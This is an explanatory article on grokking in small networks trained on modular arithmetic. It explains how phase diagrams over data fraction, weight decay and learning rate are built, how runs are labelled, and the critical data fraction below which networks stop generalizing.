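# Phase diagrams of grokking: how data fraction, weight decay and learning rate decide whether and when a network generalizes

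## The experiment behind the maps

Grokking is when a neural network learns to answer correctly on examples it has not seen long after it has fit its training examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them a little at a time until the outputs match a set of worked examples. Normally, accuracy on new examples either improves along with accuracy on the training examples or stalls, and engineers stop the run once it stalls. A network that groks gets its training examples right early, does badly on new ones for thousands of steps, and then becomes nearly perfect on those too, with no change to the set-up.

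Whether and when this happens depends on the settings of the run, such as how much of the data the network trains on and how strongly training shrinks the weights. Researchers map this dependence by training many networks over a grid of settings and recording what happened at each one. They call the map a phase diagram, after the charts in physics that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas. They can train so many networks because the networks and the task are tiny. For example, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained one network for 400,000 steps in 611 seconds on a laptop's graphics card.

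### A table with missing entries

The standard task is modular arithmetic, which is arithmetic on numbers that wrap round. On a clock face, 11 + 2 = 1. The modulus, written p, is the number at which the wrapping happens, and grokking papers often use 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. With the numbers 0 to 96 there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 ordered pairs to add and 97 possible answers, and a blind guess is right about 1% of the time. The experimenter puts some pairs into training and holds out the rest. The data fraction is the share of all pairs that go into training. At a data fraction of 0.5, the network trains on 4,704 pairs, and its held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on the other 4,705. (Papers also call this test or validation accuracy.)

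Each number is given to the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 14 comes after 13. In *Grokking*, the paper that started the field, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compare the problem to a Sudoku, because the network is trained on part of a table and has to fill in the blanks. The table is finite, so the experimenter knows exactly how much of the whole problem the network has been trained on, which isn't possible with a task like recognizing cats in photographs.

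Some experiments count a + b and b + a as one example, which cuts the table for modulus 97 from 9,409 entries to 4,753. The choice matters because a training set made from half of the full table contains the mirror images of about half the held-out questions, while one made from half of the smaller table contains none.

### One run and its two curves

Manir and Rupa trained a small multilayer perceptron, with two hidden layers of 256 units each, on addition mod 97. They used a data fraction of 0.2, which gave 1,882 training pairs and 7,527 held-out pairs. They tracked accuracy on both sets throughout training.

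Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, when held-out accuracy was about 20%. Held-out accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps, then climbed sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000. By step 400,000 it was 99.35%, with about 49 held-out pairs wrong.

Three quantities summarize such a run. The memorization time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a set threshold, here step 1,000. The grokking time is the first step at which held-out accuracy passes a set threshold, here step 33,000. The grokking delay is the difference, 32,000 steps. Manir and Rupa used a threshold of 99%, while *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026), another study of addition mod 97, uses 95%. The choice hardly matters when accuracy jumps, but it can change the grokking time a lot when accuracy rises slowly. Measuring accuracy less often can also make the recorded times later, because a crossing between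 two checks only shows up at the second one.

Manir and Rupa describe the 20% plateau as near chance, but chance is 1%. The plateau is probably due to symmetry. Their network first adds the internal codes of a and b, so it gives the same output for a + b and b + a, and memorizing the answer to one also gives it the answer to the other. With a fifth of the table in training, about a fifth of the held-out pairs have their reversed pair in the training set, which matches the plateau almost exactly. A network of this kind can therefore score well above chance without learning any arithmetic beyond the fact that order doesn't matter, and at a data fraction of 0.95 it could pass a 90% threshold that way.

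### Learning rate and weight decay

Training works by computing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are, and then the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each weight would have to move to increase it. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight a small distance the other way. The learning rate, written η, sets that distance:

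$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, t for the step and L for the loss.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whatever the gradient is doing. Its strength is written λ. Most transformer experiments on grokking use it inside an optimizer called AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient (m) and of its square (v), and divides one by the root of the other, so that weights with large gradients and weights with small ones move by comparable amounts. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, from the software library in which many researchers train networks, performs the update in two moves. It first subtracts ηλθ from the weights, then takes the gradient step. Put together:

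$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t \;-\; \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the first few steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay enters only through the factor (1 − ηλ). The product ηλ, the per-step shrinkage, is the fraction of each weight that decay removes in one step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay removes a thousandth of each weight per step, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 690 steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the base setting in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay*, halving would take about 23,000 steps. Weights that the network needs for its training examples do receive gradient, which counteracts the shrinkage.

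*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced the optimizer, sets the shrinkage factor to (1 − λ), without the base learning rate, so that learning rate and weight decay can be tuned separately. PyTorch multiplies λ by the learning rate η, so raising η along a map's learning-rate axis also increases the shrinkage.

An older method gets at the same end by adding a penalty to the loss, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. This is an L2 penalty. Its gradient is λθ, so one step of plain SGD on the penalized loss is

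$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L$$

and that is weight decay again. Loshchilov and Hutter prove the equivalence for plain SGD and also prove that it fails for Adam-type optimizers. There the penalty's gradient goes into the running averages along with everything else, and the division by √v then weakens the decay on exactly those weights that have large gradients.

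Even in SGD, the match depends on details. Without the ½ in the penalty, the decay is twice as fast for the same λ, as Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. Momentum, which carries part of each past step into the next, makes a bigger difference. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) compares the two methods with momentum at 0.95 and otherwise identical settings. A part of the weights that has no effect on the training answers shrank by 0.00208 per step with an L2 penalty and by 0.00010 with decoupled decay, a factor of about twenty. Grokking studies use both methods. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for instance, runs Adam with the penalty version and reports that the choice matters. The "weight decay" axes of two maps may therefore show different quantities, and readers should check the optimizer before comparing numbers.

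### Seeds, batches and budgets

A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It determines the network's initial weights and, depending on the study, which pairs are used for training and in what order. Manir and Rupa used the same data split in all their experiments, so their seeds change the initial weights but not the training pairs.

In full-batch training, the optimizer computes the gradient on all the training pairs at every step. In minibatch training it uses a random subset, which takes less compute per step and adds noise to the gradient. An epoch is one pass through the training data. In full-batch training that is one step, but with 4,704 training pairs and minibatches of 512 it is nine or ten. A delay given in epochs in one paper therefore has to be converted before it can be compared with a delay given in steps in another.

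The step budget is the number of steps after which the experimenter stops a run. A run that has not generalized by then is called censored, a term from survival statistics, because its grokking time is known only to exceed the budget. The baseline network in *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* was still at chance accuracy after 4,000 epochs. That is fewer than about 40,000 steps, too few for its weak decay to halve an idle weight twice, so the run gives little evidence of what the network would eventually have done.

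The treatment of censored runs, those that do not grok within the step budget, can greatly change the average grokking time. In Manir and Rupa's experiment with a two-layer perceptron, four of five seeds grokked after 34,000, 22,000, 28,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not grokked by 400,000. Manir and Rupa report the average delay over the four finished runs and list the fifth separately. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) also gives an average that counts every unfinished run as if it had grokked at the budget. Applying that rule to these five runs raises the mean grokking time from 74,000 to 139,200 steps, which is still a lower bound.

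### What Power and colleagues did

Grokking was an accidental discovery. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI wanted to know how many sums a network has to see before it can add any two numbers, and they left some runs going for days instead of hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports Alethea Power's version, in which the person in charge of the run went on vacation and forgot to stop it. The team took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, whose verb "to grok" means to understand something so completely that one becomes part of it. Power, Burda and colleagues presented a first version of *Grokking* at a workshop in 2021, and the paper that most later work cites followed in January 2022.

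They tried about a dozen operations. Most take two numbers mod 97: addition, subtraction, division, and polynomials such as x² + xy + y². The others combine elements of S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 entries. For each operation, they trained on random subsets of different sizes, up to 95% of the table in some cases. The network was a small transformer with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the symbol embeddings. It read each equation as a sequence of symbols, and the loss was computed only on the answer. The default setup was AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, minibatches of 512 or half the training set, whichever was smaller, a budget of 100,000 steps, and three seeds.

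Their best-known curve, for division mod 97 at a data fraction of 0.5, comes from a different recipe. They switched weight decay off and raised the budget to a million steps, which they say was to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Switching weight decay off can greatly lengthen this delay. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a rerun of their code on addition mod 97. Some seeds without weight decay at a data fraction of 0.4 took more than 500,000 steps to generalize, while every run with λ = 1 or 2 generalized within 6,000.

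Long delays were typical only near the smallest data fraction that still let a network generalize within the budget. With more data, the two accuracy curves moved closer together. Operations in which order doesn't matter tended to need less data. Networks never generalized on x³ + xy² + y within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Power and colleagues then asked which changes to training let the network generalize from less data. They compared nine variants on composition in S5, training each for 100,000 steps at a range of data fractions. Three used Adam without weight decay at different learning rates, and one used full batches. Others added noise to the updates or the weights, or applied dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The last two used AdamW, one with weight decay towards zero and the other with decay towards the initial weights.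 All nine fitted the training data within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, so the differences in outcome were all in held-out accuracy.

Weight decay towards zero helped most, more than halving the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other variants. Decay towards the initial weights also helped, but less. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains part, but not all, of the benefit. Noise helped somewhat. The network generalized only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten.

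The ranking is probably right, but the experiment has two limits. The default settings, AdamW with λ = 1, had been tuned partly on S5 itself, which gave the winner an advantage. Also, "needs less data" here means needing less data to generalize within 100,000 steps, and the paper's own division run generalized without any weight decay when trained ten times as long. This comparison alone therefore can't show whether a regularizer lowers the data requirement or only speeds up generalization that would have happened anyway.

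### From a sweep to a map

Repeating such a comparison over a range of values gives a sweep, and a sweep over two settings gives a map. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) drew maps like this, called phase diagrams, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*. In most of them, the axes were the learning rate and weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns internal codes into answers. They kept the learning rate for the codes themselves fixed. For each combination, they recorded how many steps the network took to reach 90% accuracy on the training examples and on the held-out examples, and used those two numbers to assign the combination to one of four phases.

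Newer grids can be much finer. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers addition mod 23, a table of 529 pairs, with 84 learning rates and 90 weight decays, and has one run in each of the 7,560 cells. Such a map can trace a boundary in detail, but a single run cannot show whether a cell near the boundary would get the same label from another seed. Another option is to test fewer settings and repeat the runs. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) tests only four values of weight decay on addition mod 10, with ten seeds at each, and reports a grok rate, the share of runs that generalize within the budget. The grok rate was 90% at λ = 0.1 and zero at λ = 1. With ten seeds per cell, the 7,560 runs of the finer map would have covered a grid of 27 by 28.

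## The four phases and how a run is assigned to one

To draw a phase diagram, a researcher has to reduce each run to one word. Liu and colleagues do this with three checks on the accuracy curves. They check whether training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps, and whether held-out accuracy passes 90% within the same budget. If both do, they count the steps between the two crossings and check whether this gap is under 1,000. The answers lead to four labels:

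| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% in time | Held-out accuracy passes 90% in time | Gap under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorization | yes | no | does not apply |
| Confusion | no | no | does not apply |

Manir and Rupa's perceptron, which memorized at step 1,000 and generalized at step 33,000, falls well within the grokking phase. Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay, the most famous grokking curve, counts as memorization under this rule because it had barely begun to generalize at step 100,000. The label "memorization" therefore means only that the network had not generalized by the time the experimenter stopped checking.

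The rule also counts only the first time accuracy crosses each threshold, so a network that reaches 90% on held-out examples and later drops back to 50% keeps its label.

### The toy model

Liu and colleagues drew most of their phase diagrams for a toy model that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 9, using ordinary rather than modular addition. The model represents each number by a trainable embedding, which in these diagrams is a single number, or a position on a line. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 units. Because the addition of embeddings is hard-coded, training only has to move the ten embeddings to useful positions and teach the decoder which answer belongs to which point on the line.

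Suppose the decoder has learned that 6 + 8 is 14. If the codes of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as the codes of 6 and 8, the decoder also answers 14 for 5 + 9, a pair it has never trained on. When the codes are evenly spaced, all pairs with the same sum land on the same point. But the decoder can also fit the training pairs when the codes are scattered at random, by learning a separate answer for each point. It then has no basis for answering held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues describe training as a competition between the codes and the decoder. They gave each its own optimizer, Adam without weight decay for the codes and AdamW for the decoder, so that they could change the speed of one without changing the other.

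They trained the model on addition in two ways. In regression, each answer is represented by a fixed random list of numbers, and the loss is the squared distance between that list and the decoder's output. In classification, the decoder scores every possible answer, and the loss is low when the right one gets a high score. Counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one example leaves 55 pairs, of which they trained on 45 and held out 10. That is a data fraction of 0.82, about twice the critical data fraction of 0.4 they found for this task.

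The other task was S3, the group of six ways to reorder three objects. Doing one reordering after another gives another of the six, and the order matters, so the table has 36 entries. The training set had 24 of them, and the other 12 were held out. Each code is a 3 × 3 matrix, and the model multiplies the two matrices instead of adding two positions.

One map, for addition as regression, plots the learning rate of the codes against that of the decoder, both from 0.00001 to 0.01. Networks with a fast decoder and slow codes memorized. Networks with fast codes and a very slow decoder generalized, but late, because the decoder trained so slowly. Comprehension required the codes to train faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

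For the remaining maps they kept the learning rate of the codes at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, with weight decay running from 0 to 10 for regression and from 0 to 20 for classification. They made one such map each for addition as regression, addition as classification and S3 as regression. All three contain the four phases in a similar arrangement:

- Memorization lies where the decoder's learning rate is high and its weight decay low. Liu and colleagues call this a fast and capable decoder.
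- Confusion lies where both are high. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 10, AdamW removes a tenth of every decoder weight at each step, so it is not surprising that the decoder can't even fit 45 sums.
- Comprehension lies towards lower decoder learning rates.
- Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization.

They then mapped three more settings on the addition task, each against decoder learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. At low learning rates, small batches gave grokking and large batches gave comprehension. Smaller initial codes also led to comprehension, and weight decay on the codes made little difference. Liu and colleagues explain the batch result by comparing training to growing a crystal, which needs gradual cooling without constant shaking. Power and colleagues found that noise in training helped somewhat, which seems to conflict with this result, but they measured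 how much data a network needs, while this map shows how late a network generalizes when it already has plenty.

All these toy maps use tiny held-out sets, so a single answer can move a cell across the border between memorization and grokking. With ten held-out sums, a network that gets nine right scores exactly 90%. It fails if the cut-off is "more than 90%", as in the definitions of the phases, and passes if it is "at least 90%", as in the description of the S3 map. On S3, 11 right answers out of 12 pass and 10 fail. Because the rule uses the first crossing, a network that reaches the cut-off by luck at a single step still passes.

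### Transformers and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues also mapped the phases of a transformer trained on addition mod 53, a setup much closer to that of Power and colleagues. Each code now had 256 numbers instead of one. They again trained the codes with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. They varied the decoder's settings over a wider range than before, with learning rates from 0.0000003 to 0.04 and weight decays from 0.01 to about 30. The same four phases appeared.

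However, weight decay did not help the toy model generalize, whereas a moderate amount made the transformer generalize much faster. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from the size of the codes. A network with 256 numbers per symbol has far more ways to fit the training pairs than it needs, and weight decay pushes it toward a simpler decoder. A model with one number per symbol has much less to simplify.

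Liu and colleagues have some indirect support for this. Over 100 seeds, they tracked how many dimensions the transformer's codes effectively used. The number rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply. By the end, the first few dimensions were enough for about 99% accuracy, so the network uses only a small part of the space it has. But the toy model and the transformer also differ in architecture and task, since the toy model learns ordinary addition and the transformer learns modular addition, and any of these differences could be responsible. Training the toy model with codes of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 numbers could show where weight decay starts to help. Liu and colleagues leave the question to further work.

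Their last map is for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They got a network to grok on MNIST, which doesn't normally happen, by training on 1,000 images instead of 50,000 and multiplying the initial weights by a constant (9 in the run they plotted). The network was a perceptron with three layers of width 200. It has no obvious split into codes and decoder, so they treated the last layer as the decoder and varied its learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.785, against weight decay from 0.00001 to 7.85. They also lowered the held-out accuracy cut-off to 60%, so a network that misreads four in ten held-out digits can still count as having generalized.

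In the MNIST map, confusion again occurs where learning rate and weight decay are both high. As both fall, the phase changes to comprehension, then grokking, then memorization. Memorization therefore occurs at a low learning rate and low weight decay, whereas in the toy maps it occurs at a high learning rate and low weight decay. The arrangement of the toy maps, which Liu and colleagues describe as universal, did not appear in their own MNIST experiment, although memorization goes with weak weight decay in both. The memorization corner of the MNIST map may also contain networks that would have generalized with more training steps.

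In *[Re] “Towards Understanding Grokking”*, Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) set out to reproduce the toy and MNIST maps. They also examined how consistent the phases are when the data and the initial weights change, which a map with one label per cell can't show, and proposed smooth phase diagrams as easier to read.

### A gap of 1,000 steps

The cut-off between comprehension and grokking is the weakest part of the rule because it is a fixed number of steps. A network that memorizes at step 400 and generalizes at step 1,300 has a gap of 900 steps, so the run is labelled comprehension. If the same run were ten times slower, the network would memorize at step 4,000 and generalize at step 13,000, and the 9,000-step gap would change the label to grokking. In both runs, the curves have the same shape and the network takes 3.25 times as long to generalize as to memorize.

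The learning rate is an axis of nearly every map here. If the steps are small enough, plain gradient descent with a tenth of the learning rate follows almost the same path but takes about ten times as many steps. Because phases are assigned by step counts, lowering the learning rate can turn comprehension into grokking with no change in how the network learns. The effect is less clean in Liu and colleagues' maps, because they lowered only the decoder's learning rate, but there is no reason to think it is absent.

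The opposite error happens with fast runs. A network that memorizes at step 20 and generalizes at step 900 takes 45 times as long to generalize as to memorize, yet the rule classifies it as comprehension. Any network that generalizes before step 1,000 gets that label, because its gap must be shorter than 1,000 steps. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained at learning rates of 0.003 or more in its sweep generalized within 1,000 steps. The paper still calls this grokking, though it notes that memorization and generalization overlap at those rates.

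The same problem affects one of Liu and colleagues' own results. They report that strong dropout brought the transformer's generalization time below 1,000 steps and that grokking vanished completely. The speed-up is real and useful, but their rule never classifies a run that generalizes that fast as grokking, so the change of label gives no information beyond the timing.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a different third check, the held-out accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95%. A run that ends with high accuracy on both sets counts as comprehension if this value is at least 50%, and as grokking otherwise. Stretching the curves in time doesn't change this value, so the slow run and the fast run above get the same label.

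The 50% cut-off can also be unreliable for addition when half the table is used for training. A network that has memorized that half and learned only that addition is symmetric would get about 50% held-out accuracy, so a small fluctuation could decide its label. Tian and colleagues' main maps avoid this problem because they use x to the power y, where the order of x and y matters.

### Other cut-offs and other labels

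Studies differ in the accuracies they require and in how long they wait:

| Study | Training cut-off | Held-out cut-off | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 90% | 90% (60% on MNIST) | 100,000 steps |
| *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, transformer map | 90% | 90% | 60,000 steps |
| Manir and Rupa | 99% | 99% | 400,000 steps |
| Tian and colleagues | 95% at the end of the run | 95% at the end of the run | 150,000 epochs for modulus 97, fewer for larger tables |

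A higher training cut-off moves runs into confusion if their training accuracy stalls just below it. It also makes the memorization time later, which shortens the gap and can turn grokking into comprehension. A higher held-out cut-off makes the grokking time later, which lengthens the gap and can turn comprehension into grokking. It also moves runs into memorization if their held-out accuracy levels off below it. For example, Manir and Rupa's run had a held-out accuracy of 99.35% after 400,000 steps, so it would probably count as memorization under a cut-off of 99.5%. As long as the rule uses first crossings, a longer budget can move a run from confusion into any of the other three phases, or from memorization into grokking or comprehension, but never in the opposite direction. Changing the permitted gap affects only the border between comprehension and grokking.

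Runs whose accuracy rises slowly are the most sensitive to the cut-offs, and they tend to lie near the borders of a phase diagram. The same border can therefore differ between two diagrams only because the researchers chose different cut-offs.

Infrequent accuracy checks can also make it harder to tell comprehension from grokking. The transformer map in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* covers addition mod 23 with 1,890 networks, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays, and accuracy is checked every 250 updates. Measured gaps are therefore multiples of 250. A gap of 900 steps could be recorded as 750 or 1,000, so a rule that separates the two phases at 1,000 steps could label the run as either one. Counting how many seeds grok, as *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* does, makes a result less dependent on one lucky run, but it still requires a cut-off to decide which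 runs count.

Some outcomes, such as collapse and forgetting, don't fit the four labels well. In the collapse reported in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), a weight decay of 10 made all of a transformer's attention heads, which determine how much each symbol influences the others, produce identical patterns. Accuracy curves alone can't distinguish this from other failures to learn. In forgetting, a network generalizes and later loses the ability. Liu and colleagues' rule classifies such a run as grokking or comprehension because its accuracy once passed 90%. Tian and colleagues' rule uses the final accuracy, so it classifies the same run as memorization, or as confusion if training accuracy also fell.

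Tian and colleagues add another label, anti-grokking. They trained on addition mod 97 with settings that produce grokking on an ordinary random split, but they split the table so that a + b and b + a were either both in the training set or both held out. Held-out accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions. By their accuracy curves, these runs are memorization. They get a separate name because they differ from runs that grok only in how the table was split.

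### The same labels as the table grows

The maps so far vary how a network trains on a fixed task. Tian and colleagues also varied the size of the task. For each of seven moduli m from 97 to 1,997, they trained networks to compute x to the power y, modulo m, on a random 50% of the (x, y) pairs, then mapped the same four phases over learning rate and weight decay.

At the small moduli, many cells are classified as memorization. As the modulus grows, memorization cells become rarer and then disappear, while comprehension cells appear and become more common. Grokking cells occur mainly at the intermediate moduli.

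Tian and colleagues explain this with what they call low-loss regions. A low-loss region is the set of weight settings at which the loss on some set of examples is below a given level. A network that has memorized is inside the region for the training examples but outside the region for the held-out ones. Each new training example adds a condition the weights must meet, so the training region shrinks as the data grows. They argue that what remains overlaps more and more with the held-out region. When the two nearly coincide, a network that fits its training examples also gets the held-out ones right, so generalization is not delayed.

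They caution that the datasets are not nested. Changing the modulus changes the answers as well as the range of the numbers, so the examples for modulus 97 are not a subset of those for modulus 197. Their argument about added conditions requires the old conditions to stay in place. They therefore treat these maps only as a comparison between different datasets, and built a nested version for their main result.

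In the nested version, answers are taken modulo 1,997 and only the range of x and y grows, from 97 values to 1,997, so every smaller dataset is part of every larger one. Memorization again vanishes and comprehension again appears, but no size has grokking cells. With the modulus fixed at 997 instead, grokking cells reappear for ranges of 197, 397 and 597. According to Tian and colleagues, grokking needs a training set large enough to determine the task but still small enough to memorize. On a harder task, a set that large may already be impossible to memorize.

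That seems plausible, but the maps support it only indirectly. No one can measure the volume of a low-loss region in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so Tian and colleagues count cells instead, which they describe as an approximate probe. A simpler explanation fits the disappearance of memorization just as well. At the largest size, the network trains on about two million pairs and, judging by its layer sizes, has roughly 900,000 weights. It probably can't store two million answers one by one, so it either finds some of the structure (comprehension) or fails to fit its training data (confusion). Tian and colleagues find many confusion cells at the larger sizes.

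Some of those confusion cells may instead reflect too little training, or none at all. Tian and colleagues cut the number of epochs as the data grew, from 150,000 at the smallest size to 2,000 at the largest. They say that the total number of updates goes up for harder tasks, but their listed batch sizes and epochs imply that it falls from 150,000 to about 62,000. A network at the largest size therefore had less than half as many updates to learn from over 400 times as many examples. After two confused runs in a row at one learning rate, they also marked every stronger weight decay as confusion without training it, so part of each confusion region is an assumption. This shortcut cut the time needed to map 121 cells on a single graphics card from about two days to one.

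None of this explains the main trend, the disappearance of the memorization cells. A smaller budget should, if anything, produce more of them, because networks that would have generalized late run out of time.

### Whether grokking is a tuning mistake

Because grokking lies between comprehension and memorization in their toy-model phase diagrams, Liu and colleagues suggest that it is an undesirable phase that comes from badly tuned hyperparameters. These are settings the experimenter chooses, such as learning rate and weight decay.

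A fair amount of the paper's evidence supports this. Adding dropout or increasing the decoder's weight decay made the transformer generalize much earlier. In the toy model, larger batches and smaller initial codes turned grokking into comprehension. The MNIST experiment may be the best support, because the network grokked only with an unusual initialization and most of the data removed, and enough regularization eliminated the delay.

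Still, the maps don't fully support this conclusion. The toy maps come from networks trained on 82% of the addition table or 67% of the S3 table. Power and colleagues found long delays mainly near the smallest data fraction at which networks still generalized, and the toy maps have no cells there. Tuning may well remove the delay when data is plentiful and only shorten it when data is scarce.

Tian and colleagues disagree with this reading more directly. They argue that the match between the data and the network decides whether grokking is possible, while learning rate and weight decay only decide how training gets there. Their maps partly support this. With operands below 97 and answers modulo 1,997, the network seems not to generalize, early or late, at any setting in the grid. On addition mod 97, comprehension cells became more common when they halved the number of layers, the number of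 attention heads and the width of the network, and became rare when they doubled all three. The same sweep over learning rate and weight decay was therefore much more likely to include a good setting for the small network than for the large one.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Both sets of maps contain comprehension next to grokking on many tasks, so an experimenter who sees a network grok should try other settings to avoid the delay. But the maps don't establish that a setting without the delay always exists. To find out, someone would have to repeat the sweep over learning rate and weight decay at smaller and smaller data fractions until networks stop generalizing.

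## The smallest data fraction from which networks generalize

A network trained on half of an addition table usually learns to fill in the other half eventually, while one trained on a twentieth of it memorizes those sums but normally doesn't generalize. The critical data fraction is the fraction below which networks stop generalizing under a given set-up. Liu and colleagues put it at 0.4 for their toy model, and a much larger study of transformers found almost the same value in 2026. The critical fraction may be a property of the task, as this agreement suggests, or it may also depend on the network, the optimizer, or when the experimenter stopped the runs. If it depends on the stopping point, longer training could move the border on a phase diagram.

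### How many sums it takes to fix a line

Liu and colleagues have an argument for the 0.4 that doesn't involve training time at all. Their toy model can answer held-out sums when the codes of the numbers 0 to 9 are evenly spaced, so the question is how many training sums it takes to force that spacing. They assume that the decoder fits every training example and never gives two different points the same answer. Suppose the training set contains 3 + 5 and 2 + 6. Both answers are 8, so both sums of codes have to land on the same point:

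$$E_3 + E_5 = E_2 + E_6$$

Training examples with equal sums produce equations like this one. An example whose sum occurs nowhere else in the training set produces none.

The ten codes are unknowns, and the equations can't determine all of them, because shifting every code by the same amount or multiplying every code by the same factor leaves every equation true. The starting point and the spacing therefore always stay free. If the equations remove all other freedom, the codes must be evenly spaced, and the decoder gets every held-out sum right as long as its answer appeared in training. If more freedom remains, the codes can satisfy every equation without being evenly spaced.

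The 0.4 comes from counting equations. There are ten unknowns, two of which can be chosen freely, so determining the rest takes eight independent equations. The number of equations is the number of training pairs minus the number of different sums among them. At a data fraction of 0.4, the 22 training pairs have about 14 different sums on average and give about 8 equations, just enough if all are independent. At a fraction of 0.29, the 16 pairs give about 5 on average. Liu and colleagues calculated that the probability of a random training set determining the line jumps near 0.4. In trained networks, the number of steps before the codes satisfied 95% of the table's equal-sum relations changed abruptly at the same fraction.

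This explains the toy model well, but it doesn't carry over to larger tables. Ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 96 has 4,753 unordered pairs. A training set of 300 pairs, 6% of the table, has at most 193 different sums and so gives at least 107 equations, while 95 independent ones are enough. Some of the 107 may be redundant, so the real threshold would be a bit higher, but the argument gives no reason for it to stay near 0.4. Liu and colleagues note that their value agrees with what Power and colleagues found for transformers. I think that agreement is due to the small table.

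The two numbers also measure different things, because the toy model's table lists each pair once, while most transformer studies list it in both orders. A random 40% of the ordered pairs includes at least one version of about 64% of the unordered pairs. When order doesn't matter, this gives the network much more information about the task than 40% of the unordered pairs would.

### A border tested like a phase transition

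A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large sample, and more gradual in a small one. Physicists therefore measure samples of increasing size and check whether the change gets sharper at one fixed place, a procedure called finite-size scaling. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied it to grokking, using the modulus p as the sample size. They chose p because raising it enlarges the task while the network stays the same, whereas making the network wider or deeper would change the kind of system under study.

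They trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 with AdamW, a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 1 and minibatches of 512, for at most 40,000 steps. The first sweep covered addition, subtraction and multiplication, with 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten data fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, and 50 seeds for each combination. The second sweep covered only addition, with six primes from 149 to 397, the eleven data fractions from 0.36 to 0.46 in steps of 0.01, and again 50 seeds for each combination. All the seeds for a combination shared one training set, so differences between them come from the initial weights and the course of training.

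The analysis needs an order parameter, a number that is low on one side of a transition and high on the other. For a magnet it is the magnetization. Bi and colleagues took theirs from inside the network. They fed each network up to 7,600 held-out pairs, recorded the 128 numbers it computed for each pair just before producing its answer, and worked out how the variation among these lists was divided over 128 independent directions. With $p_j$ as the share of the variation in the j-th largest direction, the order parameter is

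$$m = \log\frac{p_1+\dots+p_5}{p_6+\dots+p_{128}}$$

The value of m is 0 when the top five directions hold half of the variation and 2.9 when they hold 95%. Networks that have learned modular addition concentrate their variation in a few directions, so m rises when they generalize. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the last 1,000 steps of each run. It rose with the data fraction, more steeply for larger primes, but at about the same fraction for every prime.

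To locate that place, they used a quantity modelled on the Binder cumulant, a standard tool in the physics of magnets:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets denote averages over the 50 seeds. U is 2/3 when all seeds end with the same m, and it falls when they scatter widely. At a transition, the scatter should have the same shape at every size, so the curves of U against the data fraction for different primes should all cross at one point.

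The curves crossed at a data fraction of around 0.390 in the first sweep, with a spread of 0.057, and around 0.418 in the second, with a spread of 0.019. The crossings did not drift significantly as p grew in either sweep. Their exact location is less certain than the spreads suggest. The two estimates differ by 0.028, which is more than the spread of the second. The first sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so its crossings had to be interpolated. Bi and colleagues also kept only the crossings on what they call the dominant branch. Their rougher analysis of the original sweeps gave 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction, which fits the finding of Power and colleagues that networks need less data when the order of the operands doesn't matter.

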